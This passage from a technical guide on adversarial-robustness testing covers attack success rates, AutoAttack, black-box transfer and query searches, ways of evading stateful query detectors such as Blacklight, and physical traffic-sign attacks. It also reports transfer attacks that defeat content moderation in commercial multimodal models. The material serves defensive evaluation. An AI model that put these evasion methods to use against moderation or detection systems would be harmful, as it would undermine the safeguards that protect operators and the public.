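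Carlini and Wagner compared causing any error with causing a chosen one, using 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, a network with 1,000 classes, had classified correctly. Their attack always succeeded, with an average Euclidean change of 0.32 to cause any error, 0.96 to reach a random class and 2.22 to reach the least likely class. A single gradient step caused some error in 100% of images but reached a random class in only 2% and the least likely class in none. Repeating the step kept the first rate at 100% and raised the other two to 99% and 98%. A low success rate for chosen answers can therefore come from a weak attack. All these rates count successes regardless of the size of the change, so they do not show how often an attack would succeed under a fixed limit on that size.

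Success rates are easier to compare if testers follow a few conventions. The starting set should contain only inputs that the model classifies correctly, because otherwise the existing errors of a model with 80% accuracy would count as a 20% success rate before any attack. For untargeted errors, robust accuracy is the standard figure. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network above fell from 87.3% to 45.8%, so the attack succeeded on 47.5% of the images that the network had classified correctly. When the attacker wants a chosen answer, each attempt can produce that answer, another wrong answer or the correct one. The tester should report the share of each outcome and explain how they chose the targets. Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest one for each image. An operator will usually care most about the target in the threat model, such as "car"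 for a lorry at the toll camera.

*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) shows that a single success rate can hide how rarely an attack produces the content the attacker chose. Liu and Lao altered photographs to make models that answer questions about images include a chosen phrase or idea. An automatic text comparison found that 66.4% of 6,615 answers differed from the answer to the clean photograph, but a language model judged that only 0.756% contained anything related to the attacker's choice. Only two answers contained the phrase itself. The 66.4% is also an average over very different models, since one of the four never changed its answer and the other three did so at least 99% of the time. The gap between changed answers and answers with the chosen content may be smaller for other attacks, because this method passed the attack through a second network that partly erased that content.

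Targeted searches are also useful for counting errors of any kind. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted search from five random starts with nine targeted searches, one for each of the nine most likely wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large photograph collection), the targeted searches gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. For one model, robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. Each target probably sends the search in a different direction, so the search is less likely to get stuck in one place, although some of the gain may come from making nine runs instead of five. On MNIST, the untargeted search mostly did better.

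### Choosing the norm and the budget

A norm measures the size of a change. Three are common in this research. $L_0$ counts the altered features, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature. If an attacker changes 1,000 features by 0.05 each, the change is 1,000 in $L_0$, about 1.58 in $L_2$ and 0.05 in $L_\infty$. If the attacker changes one feature by 1, the change is 1 in all three. A budget of $L_\infty \le 0.05$ allows the first change and forbids the second, and a budget of $L_2 \le 1$ does the opposite. A model trained to resist one kind of change may do badly against another, so a tester should choose the norm closest to what the attacker in the threat model can do. If it is unclear which norm is closest, the tester should try at least two. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three perfectly measures how similar two images look to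 a person.

The test cannot measure robustness once the budget reaches 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, because an attacker who may change each pixel by that much can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. No classifier could achieve that against a competent attacker, so the attack must have failed. Testers can check their own code by raising the budget to 0.5, where accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

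Below that limit, testing at several budgets is more informative than testing at one. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests image models at 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 255-point scale, while many papers use only 8. A single value can hide a sudden drop in accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy under attack stayed high up to that budget but fell sharply soon above it.

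A smaller mistake is to ignore rounding. Gradient methods treat pixels as continuous, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before checking whether the attack had succeeded. They could still change Inception v3's output to any class they chose by changing each pixel by no more than one unit.

### AutoAttack as a standard battery

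Papers on defences often overstated robustness because they used a badly tuned attack or only one attack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, to reduce this problem. The tester supplies the model, the images, the norm and the budget. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the objective, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It also does this if it left the step size unchanged at the last check and the best value has not improved since. The large early steps explore the permitted range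 before smaller steps refine the best result.

One version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss and looks for any error. The other aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn and uses a loss based on the gap between logits. Its untargeted form is

$$\frac{R - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $R$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Because of the division, the loss stays the same if someone multiplies all the logits by a constant. Such scaling leaves every decision unchanged but can reduce the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each of nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses only the model's scores, so it can still work when gradients are no help.

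Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 models from published defence papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the original paper had used 180 restarts. The variety of attacks mattered. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was about 80% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40% under all four. On another, the gradient-free attack was the strongest, reducing robust accuracy to 20.4%. The other attacks succeeded on different images, which lowered the combined figure to 18.5%.

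In September 2026, AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Researchers sometimes shorten it to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits the FAB attack, cuts the runs from 100 steps to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. These cuts may be reasonable when comparing models under the same settings, but the results aren't comparable with a full run, because using fewer attacks can only leave robust accuracy the same or higher. The smaller sample also adds uncertainty. With 2,500 images and robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±2 percentage points.

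There are also criticisms of the battery itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the battery's altered images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Liu and colleagues report that their newer method, which first lowers the correct class's score and then focuses on raising the strongest rival's, beats earlier gradient attacks with less computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. It also checks only the top-ranked class, so it would miss an attack that only lowers a stop sign's score below the car's threshold. Testers of a deployed system therefore have to add searches that match the system's real decision rule.

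### One change that works on many inputs

All the attacks so far compute a new change for each input. Some attackers can't do that, because they don't see the input in advance. They can compute a universal perturbation in advance instead. The formal definition, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out, asks for a single change $v$ with

$$\lVert v \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(f(x + v) \neq f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

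where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $1 - \delta$ is the fooling rate that the attacker wants.

For a linear score such a change is easy to find, because the same pattern shifts every input's score by $-\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. In a neural network the gradient varies from image to image, so it is less obvious that one pattern should work on most of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one pattern can, and that a pattern made for one network also fools others. The paper attributes this partly to correlations between the shapes of the decision boundary around different images.

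The original algorithm goes through a training set one image at a time, starting with $v = 0$. If $x_i + v$ already changes the model's answer, the algorithm moves to the next image. If not, it finds the smallest additional change that moves $x_i + v$ across a boundary, adds it to $v$ and projects the sum back into the budget. It finds this change with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats until the answer changes. The projection may undo progress on earlier images, so the algorithm repeats its pass through the training set until the fooling rate is high enough. A tester should measure that rate on new images, since a pattern could fit the training images too closely. The rate counts every changed answer, including any that change from wrong to correct.

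Later work extends the idea to models that handle both images and text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs a universal image pattern with one replacement word that it uses across texts. *LAMP* (2026) covers models that take several images at once and notes that universal attacks on large multimodal models have received limited study.

### Why small changes are enough

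Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) says that none is widely accepted. The explanations partly overlap, so evidence for one is not always evidence against the others.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, and a linear function with many inputs can turn many tiny changes into a large one, as in the example with 1,000 weights. The success of a single gradient step supports this argument. So does Carlini and Wagner's finding that the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, as they moved in a straight line from 1,000 original images to altered versions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of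 many linear pieces and found that the original and the FGSM image lay on different pieces, with more bends between them than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The finding does refute the strict version, in which both images lie on one linear piece. But a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, so the finding does not refute the looser claim that the slope at the start is a useful guide. The slope is a worse guide on adversarially trained networks, where PGD finds errors that FGSM misses.

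In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that images contain patterns that people don't notice, which help to predict the class but which a small change can reverse. A model trained only for accuracy will use these "non-robust features". To test this, the researchers altered training images towards other classes and relabelled each one with its new class. The labels looked wrong to a person because only the non-robust features matched them, but a network trained on these images still learned to classify unaltered images. In a companion experiment, they built a dataset that kept only the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack.

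The relabelling result is hard to explain if adversarial examples are accidents of one network, but critics question how broadly it applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the fragile patterns were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and disputes that they are useful in that sense. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit fragile but useful features from those that seem to come from blind spots in one particular set of parameters. Such features probably explain many adversarial examples, but not all.

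A third explanation, which *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) credits to Gilmer and colleagues, is that inputs have many dimensions. As a simplified example, suppose each input has $n$ independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model errs on the 1% of inputs that lie beyond a flat boundary. That boundary is 2.33 units from the centre and, on average, 2.33 units from an input. An input's length is about $\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives a length of about 55, so a change of roughly 4% of that length reaches an error even though the model is 99% accurate. Real images do not follow this distribution, and the number of dimensions alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training and 95.6% after adversarial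 training, with the same number of pixels and the same budget.

More recent work examines how networks represent features internally. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so an attacker can affect one by making small changes to many unrelated ones that overlap with it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and presents it as adding to the older explanations.

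*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to the features account. Adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, so it has fewer features to represent and they overlap less. In an artificial dataset whose creators had chosen in advance which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. No such list exists for real photographs, so researchers have to infer which features are fragile from the trained model's behavior.

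## Testing when only the model's answers can be seen

Most outsiders have at most black-box access to a model, so a test that uses its gradients may overstate what they can do. Without the target's gradients, a tester can make adversarial examples on another model and try them on the target, which is called transfer, or search on the target by repeatedly changing an input based on the target's answers. Transfer may need only one query per example, but a search may need thousands, which gives the defender a chance to notice it or slow it down.

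### Carrying examples over from a substitute

To test by transfer, the tester attacks a substitute model they have full access to, then submits the altered inputs to the target. NIST's taxonomy describes training a substitute on the target's answers, and attacking several existing models together without querying the target.

Transfer works to the extent that the two models are vulnerable in the same directions. Suppose both are roughly linear near some input. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients, on the substitute and the target, of the gap between the correct class and a wrong one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. If the tester moves the input in the direction that closes the substitute's gap fastest, closing a gap $G$ on the target takes a change of Euclidean length

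$$\frac{G}{\rho \, \lVert g_t \rVert_2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, the change has to be four times as large as it would be with full access to the target. If $\rho$ is zero or negative, a larger change doesn't help.

Several papers cited by NIST found that different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. Another found that how well an attack transfers from a substitute model to the target depends on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Using several substitutes probably helps because an input change that fools all of them is less likely to exploit a quirk of one.

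Targeted examples carry over less well because the target has to give the same wrong answer as the substitute. Suppose an attacker wants a stop sign read as "yield". If the altered sign makes the substitute answer "yield" and the target answer "speed limit 80", both models are wrong, but the attack has failed on the target. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) measured this difference on open-source models that take both pictures and text. Its attack succeeded 92.1% of the time when any wrong description counted and 63.3% when the description had to match a chosen picture. On Flickr30K, another collection of photographs, the rates were 64.0% and 29.5%.

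### Results on commercial multimodal models

Even targeted transfer now works on many commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered each of 1,000 photographs so that models would describe a different, chosen photograph. Their substitutes were three versions of CLIP, a publicly available model that represents pictures and captions in a common space. The attack moves the altered picture's representation towards those of the chosen picture and its caption. It uses several of the substitutes' later layers, randomly switches off parts of the networks during the search, and penalises changes that work much better on one substitute than on another.

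With a budget of 16 on the 255-point scale, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, and between 62% and 86% on each. The researchers didn't query those models while making the pictures. They also tried smaller budgets on six of the models, with these success rates:

| Budget (of 255) | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
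| 8 | 52% | 40% | 53% | 25% | 47.7% |
| 12 | 64% | 63% | 67% | 67% | 67.3% |
| 16 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 79.7% | 81.4% |

An attempt counted as a success if a language model gave the target's descriptions of the altered and chosen pictures a similarity score above 0.5. This is a looser standard than making the target repeat a chosen phrase, as Liu and Lao tried to do. But the scoring can't have been very lenient, since an older attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time under the same rules. Another earlier attack used the same three substitutes and reached 36.2%, less than half the new attack's rate. So a low transfer rate may be due to a weak attack rather than a safe model.

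Nie and colleagues also tested content moderation, where the attacker only has to make the model answer "safe". The attack cut GPT-5.5's average detection rate across four kinds of unsafe picture from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably protect against the attack. In the main test, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%.

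The tester can also combine transfer with queries. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses a model's written answers to find vulnerable regions of a picture, then uses substitute models to compute changes concentrated there. Across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reports success rates of up to 97%, and up to 93% when it probed an open-source model instead of the target. These are best cases, so they cannot be compared with the averages above. The paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which means a root-mean-square change of at most about 8 on the 255-point scale.

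### Searching with scores

If the target returns a score for each class, the tester can make a random change, see whether it helped, and keep it or undo it. Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, does this with square patches. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full budget $\varepsilon$. Then it repeats four steps:

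1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, shift the whole square by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ from the original picture.
3. Query the target and compute the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score.
4. Keep the square if this difference has fallen, and otherwise undo it.

For the stop sign, the difference starts at 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89. The search keeps a square that reduces it to 0.85 and discards a later one that raises it to 0.87. It succeeds when the difference drops below zero. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a picture 224 pixels wide, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3 by the end of a 10,000-query search.

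Image networks commonly apply small square filters to neighbouring pixels, and a square patch completely fills the filter at more positions than any other shape with the same area. In tests on ResNet-50, a standard image network, attacks that changed square patches needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 for attacks that changed the same number of scattered pixels.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, Square Attack caused an error on every ImageNet picture that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, with a median of 11 queries. On Inception v3, it needed an average of 197 queries to cause any error and 4,584 to make the network predict a randomly chosen class, about 23 times as many. On a third network, the median for any error was one query, so the stripes the attack starts with were enough to cause an error on at least half of the pictures.

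On an MNIST model with misleading gradients, a single run of PGD left 70.6% robust accuracy, and Square Attack reduced it to 2.6%.

### Searching with labels alone

When a model returns only its top-ranked class, an attacker can't tell whether a small change has helped until the label changes. HopSkipJump, introduced by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), therefore starts with an image that already gets a wrong label and moves it closer to the original. The starting image is the original mixed with enough random noise to change its label if any error will do, or another image from the target class if the attacker wants a specific label.

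Each round begins with a binary search along the line between the current picture and the original. The attack tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats until it is very close to the decision boundary. It then sends a batch of $B$ copies, each with a small change in a random direction $u_b$. Let $\phi_b$ be $+1$ if copy $b$ gets the label the attacker wants and $-1$ if not, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average over the batch. The estimate

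$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\, u_b$$

points roughly away from the boundary, into the region where the attack succeeds. The attack takes a step in that direction, halving the step until the picture still gets the desired label, and then starts another binary search towards the original.

Round $t$ uses a batch of $100\sqrt{t}$ copies, so ten rounds cost about 2,250 queries in batches alone. Using ResNet models, Chen and colleagues measured the median Euclidean distance from the original that the attack had reached after a given number of queries:

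| Queries | CIFAR-10, any error | CIFAR-10, chosen class | ImageNet, any error | ImageNet, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

For an ImageNet image, a distance of 72 means a root-mean-square change of about 47 on the 255-point scale, which anyone would notice. A distance of 10.95 means a change of about 7. Chen and colleagues suggest that targeted searches do worse partly because they start from an arbitrary image in the chosen class and may get stuck while moving toward the original.

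NIST says recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That holds for many attacks that seek any wrong answer, but the ImageNet results show that making the model output a chosen class can take far more. A tester should therefore report how success varies with the number of queries, separately for each goal, and include failed searches.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

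Attackers need more queries when the scores are hidden. On ResNet-50, Square Attack, which uses scores, needed an average of 73 queries to cause an error with a change of at most 0.05. With labels alone, HopSkipJump's median change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. Hiding the scores thus multiplied the number of queries by more than ten, though the comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median from a different sample of pictures. Hiding the scores also inconveniences customers who use them to set their own thresholds, and response time may leak information that the scores no longer reveal.

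A limit on queries turns this extra cost into extra time. If a search needs $Q$ queries and the service allows $R$ per account per day, an attacker with $A$ accounts needs

$$T = \frac{Q}{R \times A} \text{ days.}$$

With a cap of 100 queries a day, a 10,000-query search takes 100 days on one account but one day on 100 accounts. Under the same cap, the average Square Attack on Inception v3 would take about two days on one account to cause any error and 46 days to force a chosen class. High limits offer little protection. At the time Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough to finish 10,000 queries in under six minutes.

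Commercial services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries in 2023, so 10,000 queries cost $10 to $15. Opening accounts can cost more. If identity checks made each account cost $20, an attacker could spend $2,000 on 100 accounts to finish in a day, or $200 on 10 accounts to finish in ten days. A strict cap on queries per account would also shut out honest customers with large workloads, so an operator might reserve higher limits for customers whose identity it has checked.

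Some systems naturally limit how quickly an attacker can collect answers. A haulier who drives past the toll camera twice a day would need almost 14 years to collect 10,000, even if each bill arrived immediately. A transfer attack would be a more realistic test for that camera, since the haulier could develop it on a substitute model at home.

### Detecting a search from its queries

A search for a successful attack usually sends the model many slightly different versions of the same input. Stateful detection records past queries and looks for these near-identical inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed an early version and combined it with existing defences against transfer attacks. Its detector compares each picture with the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and bans the account if they are too close. *AdvQDet* (2024) notes that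 attackers can easily get around this kind of detector by creating several accounts.

Blacklight, a later detector, compares queries across all accounts. It coarsely rounds each picture's pixel values, computes short codes called hashes from many overlapping stretches of pixels, and keeps 50 of them as the picture's fingerprint. By default, it rejects a query if about half of its fingerprint matches an earlier query's. Because storage is finite, Blacklight deletes its saved fingerprints once a day. Its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

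Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found a quicker method. A rejection means that two queries were too similar, so the attacker can use rejections to learn how far apart queries must be to get through. The method then spaces out the noisy copies, the steps and the binary searches accordingly, and replaces any query that the detector still rejects. The detector was running throughout the tests, and the attacker did not need to know which detector it was.

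The researchers added this method to six existing searches and tested them on 100 pictures per setting, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries. Without it, all six had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. The table gives the success rates with it for five of them, with the average number of queries in successful attacks in brackets.

| Search | Answers it uses | Goal | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
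|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | Chosen class | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square Attack | Scores | Any error | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Chosen class | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| SurFree | Labels | Any error | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Any error | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

Blacklight still gave some protection against attackers who saw only labels and wanted the model to assign large images to a chosen class. Feng and colleagues put the extra cost of getting past the defence at less than $1 in some cases and about $18 for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, but these figures leave out failed searches. If every failed HopSkipJump search had used all 100,000 queries, the total would have been about 128,000 queries per success, or $128 to $191. An attacker with a valuable target could still afford that, but the queries would take more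 than three years on one account limited to 100 a day.

Adjusting the detector did not solve the problem. Raising Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that it also rejected less similar queries, increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures. For a service with a million honest queries a day, that would mean 9,000 wrongful rejections instead of 2,000. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight together with another detector left success rates between 63% and 95%. Feng and colleagues also considered returning random labels instead of rejections, which would give the attacker less information, but then anyone who sent the same picture twice might get a wrong answer.

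Against the older detector that bans accounts, researchers found it easier to run the standard searches on several accounts. The searches succeeded on 98 to 100% of pictures and needed 2 to 21 accounts on average, depending on the search.

Later work has clarified the problem but not solved it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection rates for a broad class of similarity measures and analyses the trade-off with false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a new query with earlier ones individually causes both false alarms and weakness to adaptive attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) randomises a label-only search so that its queries no longer share fingerprints. On ImageNet, Blacklight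 detected none of its attacks but 95 to 100% of those by competing methods, which had no such randomisation and so were not adapted to Blacklight.

Legitimate queries can also resemble an attacker's search. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which similarity detectors may flag as malicious. It also describes a detector that counts how many of an account's queries fall near the decision boundary, which avoids comparing images with each other. However, an attacker could stay under the detector's limit by spreading the queries over many accounts.

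None of these detectors is designed to stop transfer attacks. Nie and colleagues made their pictures on CLIP, so each one can be sent to a commercial model as a single query, and a detector would have no earlier versions in its store to match it against.

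## Testing with real objects, files and text

In the searches described so far, the attacker gives the model an exact array of numbers. When an attacker alters a real object, the distance, the weather, the lens and the camera's software all affect the numbers that reach the model. When an attacker alters a program, it still has to run. These attacks are harder, but they are the ones most outsiders can try. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews attacks on the vision systems of cars and concludes that the inputs are the most exposed part. Patches, printed signs and lights cost little, and the attacker needs no access to the model or its training data.

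### One object, many pictures

An altered picture file has to fool the model only once, but an altered road sign has to fool it in many successive frames while the sign's apparent size, angle and brightness change as the car approaches. A pattern optimised for a single photograph often fails in the next one, so researchers optimise the average result over many conditions, a method known as expectation over transformation.

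Take a printed patch with pattern $p$. Let $I$ be a photograph of the scene, and let $\theta$ stand for the distance, angle, lighting and blur. The picture with the patch in it is roughly

$$g(I, p, \theta) = (1 - m_\theta) \odot I + m_\theta \odot a_\theta(p),$$

where $a_\theta(p)$ is the patch as it would look under those conditions, $m_\theta$ is 1 for the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search looks for

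$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{I, \theta}\big[\, \ell(g(I, p, \theta)) \,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is an attack objective that falls as the attack gets closer to success. At each step the tester draws a batch of scenes and conditions, pastes the patch into each, averages the gradients and changes the pattern slightly, keeping to colours that a printer can reproduce. The last stage is to print the patch and photograph it in places that the search never used. The patch can be as garish as the attacker likes. Its size and position take over the role of the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

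An attack pattern chosen for its average effect across distances may work at only some of them. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 in the logits at both 5 and 20 metres. Pattern A changes the lead to −2.0 at 5 metres and 0.8 at 20 metres, while pattern B changes it to −0.2 at both. The average lead is −0.6 for A and −0.2 for B, so a search that minimises the average picks A, which fails at 20 metres. Carlini and Wagner's objective counts any lead below $-\kappa$ as $-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the averages become 0.3 for A and −0.2 for B, so the search picks B, which works at both distances.

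Tests also have to cover the conditions an attacker would choose. Gupta and Passerone describe retroreflective patches that have no effect by day but make a system misidentify signs at night, when headlights strike the patches, so a daytime test would miss this attack. They also describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier classified it as 80 km/h.

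Ordinary light and weather also cause errors, so the tester needs pictures of the unaltered object in the same conditions. If a network fails to recognise an altered lorry in fog, the tester can attribute the failure to the pattern only if the network would have recognised the plain lorry in the same fog. Gupta and Passerone give an informal illustration with Inception v3, the image network from earlier tests. It labelled a vehicle "racer" with 12% confidence. Simulated darkness raised the confidence to 73%, and a simulated sun flare changed the label to "planetarium".

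### Stop signs, from stickers to cars on sale

The best-known physical attack used stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues optimised black and white stickers over varied views of the sign and confined them to a few areas of its surface. The classifier labelled the sign as a speed limit of 45, their chosen target, in 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, they tested a research classifier on pictures already cropped to the sign, and no car acted on its output.

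A car's software first has to find the sign in the whole frame. Later in 2018, the same group attacked object detectors, the models that do this. The stickers hid the sign from the detector they were made for in 63.5% of cases and from a different one in 18.9%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, in a car under real driving conditions.

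Such single successes don't show how most cars would fare. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs, by Eykholt and colleagues, by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and by Jia and colleagues (2022), because none of the code was public. They used two substitute detectors to generate the attack patterns for each method, then printed the patterns. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairings of car and sign. Testing each pairing with three methods and two detectors made 30 combinations.

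The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, with three runs per combination. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between models. The method of Jia and colleagues, which had worked on a commercial car in its original paper, failed on all four cars.

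Wang and colleagues think that memory may explain much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. If a single brief recognition is enough, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed throughout the approach, while one who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $d$ the distance over which it can see the sign, and $t$ the time it needs to recognise and store one. The approach then contains $m = d/(vt)$ chances. If the attack hides the sign in chance $j$ with probability $h_j$, or creates a false one with probability $a_j$, the success rates for the whole approach are

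$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j \quad \text{for hiding, and} \quad 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j) \quad \text{for a false sign.}$$

If the system has five independent chances to detect a sign during an approach, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time will hide it all five times in 59% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign only 20% of the time will create at least one in 67% of approaches.

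Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to printed stop signs that they filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table compares the average success rate per frame with the estimate for a whole approach. The transfer figures are averages over six other detectors.

| Hiding method | Full access, per frame | Full access, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
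| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack that hides a road sign can fail if it works poorly over even one range of distances. With full access to the model, the first method hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Zhao and colleagues' method for creating a false sign had a success rate of 87.6% with full access and 64.2% by transfer, so testing only for hidden signs may miss the greater danger.

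The formulas multiply the chances as if they were independent, but the light and the print stay the same throughout an approach, so successes and failures tend to come in runs. The true rate is therefore higher than the formulas suggest for hiding signs and lower for false signs. Memory can't explain the whole result either. The one car that did not remember signs also resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled did remember signs. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the patterns did not transfer to the cars' models.

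The low speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than four at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives a success rate of 9% at the lower speed and 68% at the higher. The low rate on the car-park roof is still good evidence that published attacks do not work on cars in general, but the same signs could succeed more often on an ordinary road.

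Wang and colleagues did not test targeted misclassification, where a car reads one sign as another. The outcome of such an attack would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with later ones. The attacker would have to fool the car from far away in the first case and from close up in the second. A tester can find out which applies by swapping signs as the car approaches, without using an adversarial pattern.

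### A depth camera and a surveillance camera

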